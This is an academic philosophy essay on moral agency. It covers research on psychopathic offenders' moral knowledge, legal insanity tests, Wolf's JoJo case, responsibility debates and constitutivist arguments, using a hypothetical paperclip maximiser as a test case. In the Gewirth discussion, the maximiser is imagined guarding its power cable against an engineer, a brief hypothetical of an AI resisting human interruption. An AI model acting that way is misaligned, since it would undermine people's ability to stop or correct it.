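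On Smith's version, by contrast, the maximiser can believe that injuring people is wrong and have an *m* of 0, but it is then practically irrational. Practical irrationality here must cover more than inconsistent preferences, because the maximiser's preferences meet all four of the conditions behind expected utility. Whether reason forbids its indifference is a separate question. A definition that required only moral beliefs could include the maximiser, but adding a requirement of practical rationality in Smith's sense would exclude it. If externalism is true, moral beliefs are compatible with any value of *w*.

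The standard internalist reply to the amoralist is that such a person uses moral words only "in inverted commas". When amoralists say that an action is wrong, they mean that other people call it wrong. Smith compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses colour words correctly with the help of a machine. We might hesitate to say that this person fully has the concept of red, even if they never misapply the word.

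If the reply is right, we could still count the maximiser as a moral agent by requiring only knowledge of what people call wrong, but that requirement would be too weak. An anthropologist can know which actions a society considers taboo without seeing any reason to avoid them. However, the maximiser may know more than this. It may understand that the injury will hurt, that the victim has done nothing to deserve it, and that these facts make option A wrong. An anthropologist who understood a taboo this well could probably say whether it was justified.

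Fischer and Ravizza want their theory to be neutral about the nature of reasons for action, but Ramirez argues that their replies to the problem of psychopaths depend on a form of internalism.

### What psychopathic offenders know

Zarpentine argues that amoralists exist and that some are psychopaths. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist, which covers traits such as superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers have tried to find out whether psychopaths know right from wrong, which is a separate question from whether we may blame them.

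James Blair's 1995 study is the best-known evidence that psychopaths don't know what is right. It used a task that psychologists had designed to test children. As Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three agree that it's fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but deny that the teacher's permission makes it fine to hit someone. They treat talking in class as breaking a convention and hitting as a moral wrong. Blair described both kinds of transgression to psychopathic and non-psychopathic criminals in England, and asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether an authority's permission would make it acceptable. Only the non-psychopaths distinguished between the two kinds.

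The sample was small. The psychopaths tended to err by saying that no transgression was acceptable, whoever allowed it. They answered as if conventions were moral rules, which does not fit Zarpentine's suggestion that psychopaths think of morality as just another convention. They may have wanted to make a good impression and thought condemning everything was the safest way to do so.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012) repeated the test with 109 incarcerated offenders, who had varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group from outside prison. They made the task a forced choice so that it was harder to answer strategically. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well they distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. Some narrower psychopathic traits helped explain performance, as did some variables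 unrelated to psychopathy. This is better evidence than Blair's because the sample was much larger and condemning everything no longer worked as a strategy.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), used moral dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas and answered yes or no to a question like "Would you do this?" Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a trolley from five people towards one. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

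All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harms than to personal ones, and Cima and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (P = 0.81). They also gave everyone a questionnaire with questions such as how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. The average scores were 276 for the psychopaths, 286 for the healthy men and 290 for the other offenders, and these differences weren't significant either. In a separate test, a stressful task raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.

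The study gives better evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong than that they don't care. Cima and colleagues didn't measure whether the men cared about doing wrong, but inferred that the psychopaths didn't from their crimes and weak emotional responses. The evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong is also limited, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. They test whether psychopaths judge like other people, not whether they judge correctly. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could also have missed a real difference. In four of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths approved of it more often than the other groups by 20 to 40%.

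Asking people what they *would* do is also a problem, since a person could answer yes and still think the act wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked about choice and judgment separately and reported a difference only in choice. We would expect this pattern from people who know what is right and give it less weight. But if Tassy and colleagues are right, it is slightly puzzling that Cima and colleagues found no difference when they asked about choice.

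Later research suggests that any gap in moral judgement is small. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. The gap may also depend on the kind of harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening others but barely affected judgements about physically hurting them. Someone with psychopathic traits might therefore know that it is wrong to break a person's arm but be much less clear about why it is wrong to threaten to do so.

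Research on dilemmas has also become more precise. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that estimate separately how sensitive people are to consequences, how sensitive they are to moral norms, and how much they prefer not to act. The most consistent finding is that people with more psychopathic traits are less sensitive to moral norms. Many of the participants were online workers, not offenders. It is also hard to tell from this result whether people didn't know a norm or knew it and didn't care, because both could lead to the same answers.

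Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the study of 109 offenders, now thinks that psychopaths lack something that such tests miss. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes experiments in which he and his collaborators showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured their automatic reactions, which came in under a second. Prisoners low in psychopathy reacted negatively to moral wrongs. Those high in psychopathy reacted much less or not at all, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that they use moral language in inverted commas.

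These reactions are hard to fake, which is an advantage with people who lie habitually. But indifference explains a missing reaction at least as well as a lack of understanding does. A judge who had tried hundreds of murder cases might stop reacting to the word "murder" without forgetting why murder is wrong.

Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, distinguishes two ways someone can be insensitive to a moral reason. They may be aware of it but not moved by it, or they may be unaware of it. The lack of awareness can also take two forms. A man might not realise that a woman doesn't consent to something, or he might know that she doesn't consent but fail to see this as a reason to stop. Finlay thinks it would be too easy to escape blame if being unmoved were enough to excuse someone.

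Finlay concluded from the evidence available to him that psychopaths are often unaware of moral reasons, because they understand other people's emotions poorly. He also thinks they defer to ordinary people when making moral judgements. They often justify these judgements by citing "the rules", but give the rules no weight in their own decisions. However, he noted that other researchers disputed the evidence of poor moral judgement, and the study of 109 offenders has since weakened it further.

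Psychopaths are also an imperfect model of the maximiser because, as Finlay points out, they feel less fear and often act against their own interests. The maximiser, by contrast, gives a fine its full weight. Suppose an impulsive agent with a *w* of 0 treats a future fine of 3 clips as only 0.9. Option A is then worth 9.1, so the agent injures someone despite the fine. This agent has trouble with reasons in general, so its behaviour is weaker evidence about whether someone can be indifferent to moral reasons alone.

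The experiments suggest that many psychopathic offenders know that ordinary physical harms are wrong but are much less moved by that knowledge than other people are. The experiments don't show that anyone understands morality completely and gives it no weight. An internalist can still say that the offenders' moral beliefs are partial or borrowed from others, and an externalist can say that they are ordinary beliefs without the usual motivation.

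### Knowledge and motive in the law

Courts have had to decide what an offender must know and be able to do to be held responsible. The M'Naghten rule, which English judges set out in 1843, excuses a defendant who, because of a disease of the mind, did not know what they were doing or did not know that it was wrong. Sanity under this rule doesn't require good motives, so a murderer who knew that murder was wrong but didn't care counts as sane, as does the maximiser.

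"Wrong" could mean morally wrong or against the law. Brink and Nelkin note that British courts have focused on the legal meaning and that American jurisdictions are divided. The difference could matter for someone who has learned what the law forbids but doesn't grasp why any of it is immoral.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, first published in 1962 as a guide for lawmakers, has a broader test than the M'Naghten rule. It excuses people who, because of a mental disease or defect, lack "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that their conduct is wrong or criminal, or to conform to the law. The M'Naghten rule requires complete incapacity and counts only a lack of knowledge. The Code could therefore excuse someone like Phineas Gage.

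The part of the test about conforming to the law doesn't help the maximiser, because it can conform whenever the fine is high enough. Morse wants to remove this part, partly because he doubts that we can distinguish an urge someone couldn't resist from one they didn't resist. Brink and Nelkin reply that this is a problem of evidence, no worse than distinguishing someone who couldn't recognise a wrong from someone who didn't bother to.

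The word "appreciate" makes it harder to keep goals out of the test. If it means understanding why an action is wrong, a person with any goals at all can do that. If it means feeling the wrongness as a reason to stop, people who are indifferent enough have an excuse. Sinnott-Armstrong favours something close to the second meaning and argues that psychopaths should be found not guilty by reason of insanity, although he would still confine them securely.

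The Code partly guards against this by excluding from "mental disease or defect" any abnormality that shows itself *only* in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. A court therefore can't infer that someone is ill just because they keep doing terrible things.

Cima and colleagues suggest that courts should consider whether an offender acted "caringly" as well as knowingly. They don't explain whether a lack of care should excuse an offender or count against them. If it were an excuse, an agent with a *w* of 0 would escape punishment for choosing option A, while an agent with a *w* of 0.5, which made the same choice but minded slightly, would be punished.

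## Is a being that cannot grasp moral reasons a moral agent?

The paperclip maximiser can explain why it is wrong to injure people, but another being might plan just as well and be unable to see anything wrong with injuring them. The best-known example is JoJo, whom the philosopher Susan Wolf invented in her 1987 paper *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. His father gives him a special education and lets him observe his daily work as ruler, and JoJo grows up with his father's values. As an adult he sends people to prison, to torture chambers or to their deaths on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers emphatically that he does.

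Wolf aimed the example at what she called the deep self view. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) describes it as the view that people are responsible for an action if their will governs the action and their deep self governs their will. Frankfurt locates the deep self in our desires about our own desires, and Gary Watson, in his early work, located it in our values. On this view, a kleptomaniac isn't responsible for stealing, because the urge doesn't come from the deep self, whereas JoJo's cruelty does come from his deep self. Wolf still thinks it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

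JoJo had no say in forming his deep self, but neither did the rest of us, so that doesn't set him apart. *Wolf on Freedom*, by Sider, quotes Wolf's point that even the self that steps back to question what our parents taught us is their product. So she adds a different condition, that the deep self must be sane. She starts from the M'Naghten rule and defines sanity as the ability to recognise both facts and values for what they are. JoJo can recognise facts but not values. Wolf also thinks that the slave owners of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of an earlier generation were less than fully responsible, because their societies strongly encouraged what they did.

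In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Wolf described the requirement as an ability to act in accordance with "the True and the Good", which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, explains that a person has this ability when they have the skills and knowledge to do the right thing and nothing prevents them from using these. Wolf gives the example of Rose, a professor who has the ability but watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose can see what she ought to do and nothing stops her, so we can fairly blame her. Tony, whose upbringing resembles JoJo's, can't see what he ought to do, so he isn't fully responsible.

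### Access to good values

Wolf requires responsible people to have access to good values, but not to hold those values or act on them. Rose counts as responsible even though she does the wrong thing, as would a torturer who grew up among decent people and could have seen what was wrong with torture. So some people with good goals and some with bad goals meet the definition, which makes it weakly independent.

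Wolf's account of responsibility isn't value-neutral, because it treats praise and blame differently. Wolf imagines a woman who sees a child drowning and jumps in to save him. The woman understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she couldn't have stayed on the beach. Wolf thinks she deserves praise anyway, but that people who can't help doing something wrong don't deserve blame. Wolf bases both verdicts on whether the person can do the right thing for the right reasons. The rescuer has this ability, since she uses it.

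| | Values the right things, for the right reasons | Values the wrong things |
|---|---|---|
| Could have acted on other values | Responsible | Responsible, like Rose |
| Could not have acted on other values | Responsible, like the rescuer | Not responsible, like JoJo |

In the bottom row, the verdict depends on whether the person's values are good. Suppose JoJo had a twin who was raised by a kind family in equal isolation and learned to value other people's lives as thoroughly as JoJo learned to value power. Neither twin chose his upbringing or can now escape it. On Wolf's view, the kind twin is responsible and JoJo is not. Sider, comparing JoJo's upbringing with his own, says that it took away JoJo's freedom solely because it was "morally incorrect".

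A defender of Wolf could reply that the twins differ in *c* as well as in *u*, because the kind twin sees something real that JoJo doesn't. This is a fair reply about the twins, but the same problem arises with the two nurses, who see equally well. Suppose that each nurse always chooses the option with the highest utility and can't change the utility function. The kind nurse then can't leave a patient in pain, and the cruel nurse can't bring relief. Wolf holds that a person can deserve praise when their psychology makes a good action inevitable, but can't deserve blame when it makes a bad one inevitable. Replacing *u* with 1 − *u*, without changing what the nurse knows, therefore turns someone who deserved praise into someone we can't blame. Wolf can still blame an ordinary cruel nurse by saying that human psychology usually leaves another choice open, as it did for Rose, but she can't say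 this about a being whose fixed utility function settles every choice.

One way to make the bottom row value-neutral is to stop praising people like the rescuer. An ancient author wrote that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Russell quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that this, taken literally, praises Cato's constitution and not Cato. The other way is to blame people who couldn't have done otherwise.

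Fischer and Ravizza take the second way in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992). They imagine that Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max, who likes the plan but worries that Joe will lose his nerve, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him go through with it if he wavered. Joe never wavers, so the device never does anything. He couldn't have done otherwise, yet he is surely to blame for the child's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of such examples ask how someone in Max's position could know in advance what Joe will do. Some philosophers will deny that Joe is responsible if his decision was already inevitable, and if it wasn't, perhaps he could have done otherwise.

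Even if the example works, it shows little about JoJo. Unlike Joe, who can see that drowning a child is wrong, JoJo can't see that torture is wrong. His upbringing also produces the cruelty it makes inevitable, whereas Max's device plays no part in what Joe does. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a narrower asymmetry might survive for cases where whatever makes an action inevitable also brings it about.

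It is also hard to tell who has the ability Wolf requires. Russell argues that Rose's failure might have causes she didn't control, such as stress or a poor moral education, and that if we knew enough about any wrongdoer we might find a similar excuse. Wolf concedes that we often can't be certain how hard it was for someone to act better. Faraci and Shoemaker found that their students resisted excusing JoJo because they could hardly believe he was unable to recognise that torture is wrong. The students stopped resisting only when the story was set on an island with no links to the outside world. A more realistic JoJo is harder to distinguish from a torturer who could have known better. In a later survey, people also blamed JoJo to some extent.

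### Two senses of responsibility

People may hesitate over JoJo because his cruelty tells us a great deal about him, but it may be unfair to expect him to behave better. Watson later distinguished these two considerations as attributability and accountability. Levy (2005) explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that an action is attributable to someone if it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value. If they are also accountable for it, others may fairly make demands of them and resent the breach. They are accountable only if they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid breaking the standard.

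This opportunity can be indirect. A doctor who harms patients through lack of skill may be unable to do better during the operation, but is still accountable, because nobody has to take a job they know they can't do. JoJo had no such choice about becoming the person he is. Watson discusses a similar real case, the serial killer Robert Harris, who may never have had a genuine chance to become a better man, although the attitudes behind his killings were his own.

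Most of the argument about these two senses concerns idealised psychopaths. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, describes them as rational in general but constitutionally unable to see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. The offenders that psychologists study may not fit this description, since many seem to know right from wrong. The idealised psychopath is still useful because it isolates one missing ability in a being that can otherwise plan, reflect and get on in society.

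| Position | Is cruelty attributable to the psychopath? | Is the psychopath accountable? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Nelkin | No | No |
| Gary Watson | Yes | No |
| T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert | Yes | Yes |

Watson thinks psychopaths are cruel as well as dangerous, because they can reflect on the pain they cause and endorse it. Sinnott-Armstrong, who would excuse psychopaths in court, agrees that they are clearly responsible in the attributability sense. But Watson thinks we can't intelligibly hold them to moral demands, because they have no capacity for "moral reciprocity or mutual recognition". They might learn that we want them to stop and will punish them if they don't, without being able to understand that they owe it to us to stop.

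Scanlon, Smith and Talbert think that if an action really expresses someone's attitudes, that is enough to blame them for it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, calls this single kind of responsibility "answerability". To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. We can sensibly ask people to justify their contempt for someone, even if they never chose to feel it, but not their height or their heartbeat, because these don't reflect any judgement about reasons.

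David Shoemaker, by contrast, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: attributability, answerability and accountability. He argues, for example, that a serial killer's mother may be unable to stop loving a son she judges worthless. In his view, her love is attributable to her because it reflects her character, but it isn't based on reasons, so asking her to justify it is pointless. Smith suspects that the love does rest on reasons, such as years of shared history, but admits she can't prove it. Her better argument is that Shoemaker's test for attributability includes too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder also explains much of what a person feels and does, but we don't call someone with the disorder a coward for being too afraid of contamination to leave the house. We would if we thought that staying home reflected their judgement of what mattered.

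Shoemaker distinguishes answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George ignores Martha's hints every year and gives her carnations, the flowers she likes least, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that the affairs differ only in being much worse. If Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations, nothing about George or what he had done would have changed, so her anger can't turn one kind of responsibility into another.

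This is convincing about George, who can understand both complaints. It is less clear that we can ask a psychopath to justify an attack. He can tell us his reason, perhaps that he wanted money for beer. But he can't understand why we consider it a bad reason, so he can answer only as he might explain a move in a game.

Levy thinks that Smith and Scanlon fail to distinguish a bad person from a blameworthy one. In his most awkward case for Scanlon, a neuroscientist secretly removes some of a man's brain tissue, which makes him cruel. Scanlon holds that the resulting attitudes don't belong to the man if the change is temporary, but that they do if it is permanent and he doesn't reject them. Suppose the man does something cruel this afternoon. Whether he is to blame then depends on whether the neuroscientist soon puts the tissue back, which might depend on whether the fridge she keeps it in is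 working. This is a good objection to using permanence as a test. It doesn't refute the general view that we can blame people for attitudes that are their own, but anyone who holds that view needs another way to tell which attitudes those are.

### Psychlops and the creature that enjoys pleasing people

Watson invented a simple creature called Psychlops to find out how much a being has to understand before it can be malicious. Psychlops can judge that a thing's flavour is a reason to eat it, and that an action is worth doing if it leads to something tasty. Every practical judgement it can make derives from these two. If Psychlops eats a person, it treats the person's death as not mattering. Watson thinks it is "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious".

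Psychlops could be simple in two ways. It might have few abilities, so that it can hardly plan or understand anyone, or it might have a simple goal, since it does everything in order to eat tasty things. A brilliant Psychlops that ran a company and negotiated treaties in order to eat well would have a simple goal but many abilities, much like the paperclip maximiser. If we exempt Psychlops for its lack of ability, the exemption depends only on *c*. If we exempt it for its simple goal, our definition is no longer fully independent of the utility function. It is still value-neutral, because a wish to eat as few tasty things as possible is equally simple.

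Watson thinks that people who call human psychopaths malicious can point out that psychopaths are much more complex than Psychlops. They live among us as colleagues, competitors and relatives, and can take attitudes that affect these relationships. Some enjoy causing pain, and some oppose what others want just because others want it. But Nelkin argues that if psychopaths can't see anyone's interests as a source of reasons, this complexity may not make them capable of any more ill will than Psychlops. In her view, psychopaths fail to respect us, but this failure doesn't amount to disrespect.

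Nelkin supports this with her own example, a creature Talbert calls the pro-social psychopath. It likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and watching other people enjoy themselves, and it may like causing their enjoyment even more than watching it. But it has no moral understanding and doesn't take anyone's interests as a reason to act.

This creature has harmless goals. We can even suppose that its utility function is the number of people it makes happy, which many kind people would be glad to have. It still isn't a moral agent in the sense of a being that can act for moral reasons. It brings a patient painkillers because it likes to see patients smile, and it couldn't understand that the patient has a claim on its help. So whether a being's goals are good or bad doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent. Wolf's definition would also exclude this creature, because the creature does the right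 things for the wrong reasons.

### The symmetry argument

Nelkin thinks that nobody would call this creature kind, and that we therefore shouldn't call the psychopath cruel. With Talbert's suggestion about what she means by acting "for the sake of" someone, her argument runs as follows:

1. Being kind to people requires doing something for their sake.
2. Doing something for people's sake requires seeing their interests as reasons in their own right.
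3. The pro-social creature can't see anyone's interests in this way, so it isn't kind.
4. Cruelty requires moral understanding that parallels what kindness requires.
5. The psychopath lacks this understanding, so the psychopath isn't cruel.
6. Serious moral blame requires cruelty, contempt or similar ill will, of which the psychopath is incapable. So the psychopath isn't open to serious moral blame.

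The fourth premise needs the most support. Nelkin isn't sure what cruelty's counterpart to acting for someone's sake would be. She is confident only that enjoying someone's pain, or even enjoying causing it, isn't enough for cruelty. In her view, cruelty also requires a judgement with moral content, such as that the victim's moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop. A psychopath, who has no concept of moral standing, can't make this judgement.

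Even if we accept symmetry, Nelkin's creature may not be the psychopath's true opposite. Suppose a pill gave her creature the same enjoyment without anyone else being happy. If it only wants the enjoyment, it will take the pill and leave people alone, which seems a good reason not to call it kind. The corresponding psychopath would take the pill and stop hurting people. But some psychopaths, as Watson describes them, oppose other people's aims as such, and they would refuse the pill. Their opposite is a being that promotes people's aims because they are those people's aims. It would be natural to call such a being kind, even if it had no idea of a right or a duty, and by symmetry the psychopath who refuses the pill would be cruel.

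Talbert accepts the symmetry for the sake of argument and questions the claim about kindness. He suspects the beer and cigarettes make us think worse of the creature than we should. We could instead imagine one that enjoys poetry, opera and a glass of wine with dinner, enjoys sharing them, and happens to like pleasures that help people flourish. It wouldn't love anyone, but we don't ask strangers to love us. When a stranger helps us and says not to thank them because it was a pleasure, we are still grateful, even if we believe them. Talbert thinks something like gratitude towards the creature would likewise make sense, since it is attracted to something we think people ought to be attracted to. By symmetry, something like resentment towards the psychopath would also make sense.

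Whether resentment can fit a psychopath depends on what resentment is. Talbert assumes that an emotion represents its object in some way and is fitting if it does so accurately, as fear is fitting if the thing we fear is dangerous. Resentment might include the thought that someone wronged us and *could have recognised* the moral reasons not to. If so, resenting a psychopath is always a mistake. Or it might include only the thought that someone intentionally, and without justification, treated us in a way we didn't deserve, which can be true of a psychopath. Talbert prefers the second account, but adds that if the first is right, some very similar emotion will still fit the psychopath. This makes his position safer but less interesting, because Nelkin could agree that victims may feel something very like resentment and still say that the psychopath isn't a fitting target of resentment itself.

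Talbert makes a stronger argument by comparing two attackers. Both knowingly injure you to get what they want, and neither considers whether this is justified. One could have recognised that it was wrong, but the other is a psychopath and couldn't. What actually went on in their minds was the same, and Talbert doesn't see why an ability the first attacker never used should make such a difference to how we may feel about the attack.

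He therefore charges that Nelkin's argument proves too much. Nelkin says that real indifference is possible only for someone who is "aware of something and still does not care". But the first attacker wasn't aware of the moral reasons either. If cruelty and contempt require awareness, then people are blameworthy only if they actually understood at the time that what they were doing was wrong, and being able to understand morality isn't enough. A driver who blocks an ambulance entrance without wondering whether anyone might need it would escape blame, as would many ordinary wrongdoers.

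Gideon Rosen argues that people are blameworthy only if they knew they were doing wrong, or if their ignorance results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. Because we rarely have good evidence of such knowledge, he thinks we should be sceptical about blaming anyone. William FitzPatrick replies that we may blame people for their moral ignorance if we could reasonably have expected them to avoid or correct it.

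Nelkin could use FitzPatrick's reply. We can reasonably expect the driver to think about ambulances, but we can't reasonably expect a psychopath to appreciate what he is unable to appreciate, so an unused ability can matter after all. But it then matters because it affects what we may fairly demand of people, not because it changes the attitude they express. This is a good reason to deny that psychopaths are accountable, but it doesn't show that they aren't cruel, so it supports Watson's position better than Nelkin's.

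Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* supports a conclusion like Watson's with a different argument. Levy argues that even if psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions lack the content that full blame needs. This would excuse them without relying on the claim that they don't know moral rules, which the experiments on offenders have made harder to defend.

### Would aliens be right to resent us?

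Shoemaker also puts the rest of us in the psychopath's place by imagining aliens who share most of our morality but think it wrong to walk on grass, because of what this does to the grass. We can learn the rule and repeat it, but we can't see the bending of a blade of grass as a reason to stay on the path. Shoemaker thinks the aliens couldn't fairly hold us accountable for walking on it. If so, it seems we can't fairly hold psychopaths accountable for ignoring reasons they can't see.

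Talbert rejects this conclusion about psychopaths, and the account of resentment he prefers suggests why. We walk on the grass on purpose and judge that the damage is no reason to stop. If the aliens are right about what grass deserves, they could be indignant on its behalf even if we cannot understand them. Many people will find this hard to accept, but they may be assuming that the aliens are wrong about grass.

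The comparison also leaves out that a psychopath knows his victims are in pain and want it to stop, whereas we have no evidence that grass minds when we step on it. To make the cases more alike, suppose that walking on grass caused the aliens terrible pain, and that we knew this and did it anyway. They would have a much better case for resenting us. Someone on Shoemaker's side can reply that we would then be ignoring a reason we can understand, since we know why pain matters, and that the psychopath still doesn't know this. The dispute therefore depends on whether a being can know that its victim is in agony and desperate for the pain to stop, yet have no idea that this is a reason to stop causing it.

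In a more direct argument, Shoemaker infers from psychopaths' emotional deficiency that they are insensitive to moral reasons, and from this insensitivity that they are not criminally responsible. Finlay objects that the argument either uses "insensitivity" in two senses or conflicts with the evidence about psychopaths. The alien example avoids the conflict with evidence because Shoemaker can stipulate that we cannot see what the aliens see.

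### Which position is most independent of goals?

Of the three positions on psychopaths, the one that Scanlon, Smith and Talbert share depends least on what a being wants. It requires a being to make judgements about reasons and act on them, as people do in ordinary life. The cruel nurse, the idealised psychopath and the creature that enjoys pleasing people can all do this, and so, presumably, can the paperclip maximiser. If we swapped their utility functions without changing their ability to reason, they would all still qualify. Talbert also cites psychopaths' capacity to oppose other people's interests as such, which a being interested only in paperclips might never use. But his main argument requires only the judgement that a victim's injury is no reason to stop, and the maximiser makes that judgement whenever it injures someone to make another paperclip.

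Nelkin's and Watson's positions can be value-neutral too. If being accountable requires the ability to grasp moral reasons, neither the pro-social creature nor the psychopath is accountable, even though one likes to see people happy and the other likes to see them suffer. M(*c*, *u*) and M(*c*, 1 − *u*) are both 0 when *c* doesn't include this ability. When it does, both can be 1, and the cruel nurse is accountable along with the kind one. Nelkin complicates this elsewhere by defending a version of Wolf's asymmetry, which treats people who can't help being good differently from people who can't help being bad.

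Whether such a requirement is also *fully* independent depends on whether a being with a *w* of 0 can grasp moral reasons, which is the problem that came up with Aleks and the maximiser. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert avoid this problem by not requiring a grasp of moral reasons, but their view has significant drawbacks. It allows a being to be blameworthy without being able to act for a moral reason, so it defines a kind of responsibility rather than moral agency in the working sense. It also leaves little room for someone who is bad but not to blame, which is how many people would describe JoJo. And it loses the connection between blaming someone and asking them to understand what they did. The victims of a being that can't grasp moral reasons may resent it and tell it so, but their complaint would mean about as much to it as the aliens' complaint about the grass means to us.

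## Does being an agent commit a being to moral goals?

The cruel nurse, the psychopath and the paperclip maximiser all act on purpose, and the disputes about them concern what else a moral agent needs. Some philosophers think that acting on purpose already commits a being to morality, whatever it wants. If this commitment meant that every agent had moral goals, no moral agent could have thoroughly bad goals. The exchange test would then fail, because the kind nurse would no longer be an agent once given a cruel utility function.

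Philosophers call this kind of view constitutivism. A constitutivist grounds the norms that apply to a thing in what makes it that kind of thing (International Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2020). For example, trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, so a chess player has a reason to make moves that lead to checkmate. According to Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), constitutivists have to show both that moral norms follow from features every agent has and that being an agent isn't optional in the way that playing chess is.

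### From a purpose to everyone's rights

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) begins with a person who does something voluntarily for a purpose. Gewirth asks what this person has to accept to avoid contradicting themselves. Put in the first person, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I am acting for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
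2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and some basic well-being to pursue them.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as goods I can't do without.
4. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

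Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong summarises it as a requirement that all agents respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong also reports that some researchers have used Gewirth's approach to argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave morally.

The first three steps are fairly plausible, and they hold for good and bad purposes alike. The cruel nurse needs to be able to move around the ward as much as the kind one does. Critics mostly attack the fourth step, which goes from "I need this" to "you ought not to take it". The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that someone can want others not to interfere, and resist them if they do, without thinking that those others are under any obligation. The paperclip maximiser needs electricity, so it will guard its power cable, but it doesn't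 have to think that an engineer who cuts the cable has done wrong.

Gewirth replies that if I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone, I accept that they may take it, and this contradicts my belief that I must have it. But a chess player can think "I must keep my queen" and accept, without contradiction, that the opponent may capture it. Gewirth could answer that nobody has to play chess, whereas everyone who acts needs freedom. That makes the need for freedom more serious, but it doesn't show that others ought to respect it.

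Without the fourth step, the sixth establishes much less. If I only have to accept that I have a reason to protect my own freedom, then consistency only requires me to accept that you have a reason to protect yours. The maximiser can accept that and still try to stop you from protecting it.

### From holding oneself together to the moral law

Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, starts from the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in them. An action has to come from the whole person, unlike a twitch, which comes from only a part. People have conflicting impulses, so to act, they have to decide which to follow. Korsgaard thinks we make ourselves into unified agents by deciding this way, a process she calls self-constitution.

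Korsgaard argues that an agent's decision has to rest on a principle, because if the strongest impulse determined the action, there would be no agent apart from the impulses. The principle also has to be general, because acting on a principle that applied only to one moment would be no different from following an impulse. She concludes that every agent has to follow Kant's categorical imperative, which requires agents to act only on principles they could will as universal laws.

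The cruel nurse seems able to act on a general principle, such as "Make patients wait whenever I can get away with it", which gives the nurse the same aim every night. Korsgaard recognizes this problem in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She says that a law covering only the desire of the moment makes someone a "wanton", a law covering a person's whole life makes them some sort of egoist, and only a law covering every rational being is the moral law.

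Korsgaard tries to show that even an egoist is committed to the moral law by arguing that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. On her view, if I understand that your pain gives you a reason to want it to stop, I already feel some of the force of that reason. But a person could fully understand your reason and still treat it only as a fact about you. A cruel nurse, for example, could enjoy hiding painkillers because the nurse knows that patients have every reason to want them.

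Other philosophers sympathetic to Kant share this worry. In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2023) argues that views like Korsgaard's can't derive definite norms from agency and can't explain why morality is social, because they treat agents as separate individuals. Samuel therefore proposes a social conception of agency. If being an agent involved standing in relations with other agents, Korsgaard's last step would be easier to justify, but we would need an argument that a solitary planner such as the maximiser isn't an agent.

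### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that constitutivism would fail even if all its claims about agency were true. Suppose nobody can be an agent without aiming at self-constitution. Someone could still reply, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", meaning a being very like an agent but without this aim. Just as the rules of chess give me reasons only if I have a reason to play chess, the rules of agency should give me reasons only if I have a reason to be an agent, and those rules alone can't supply that reason.

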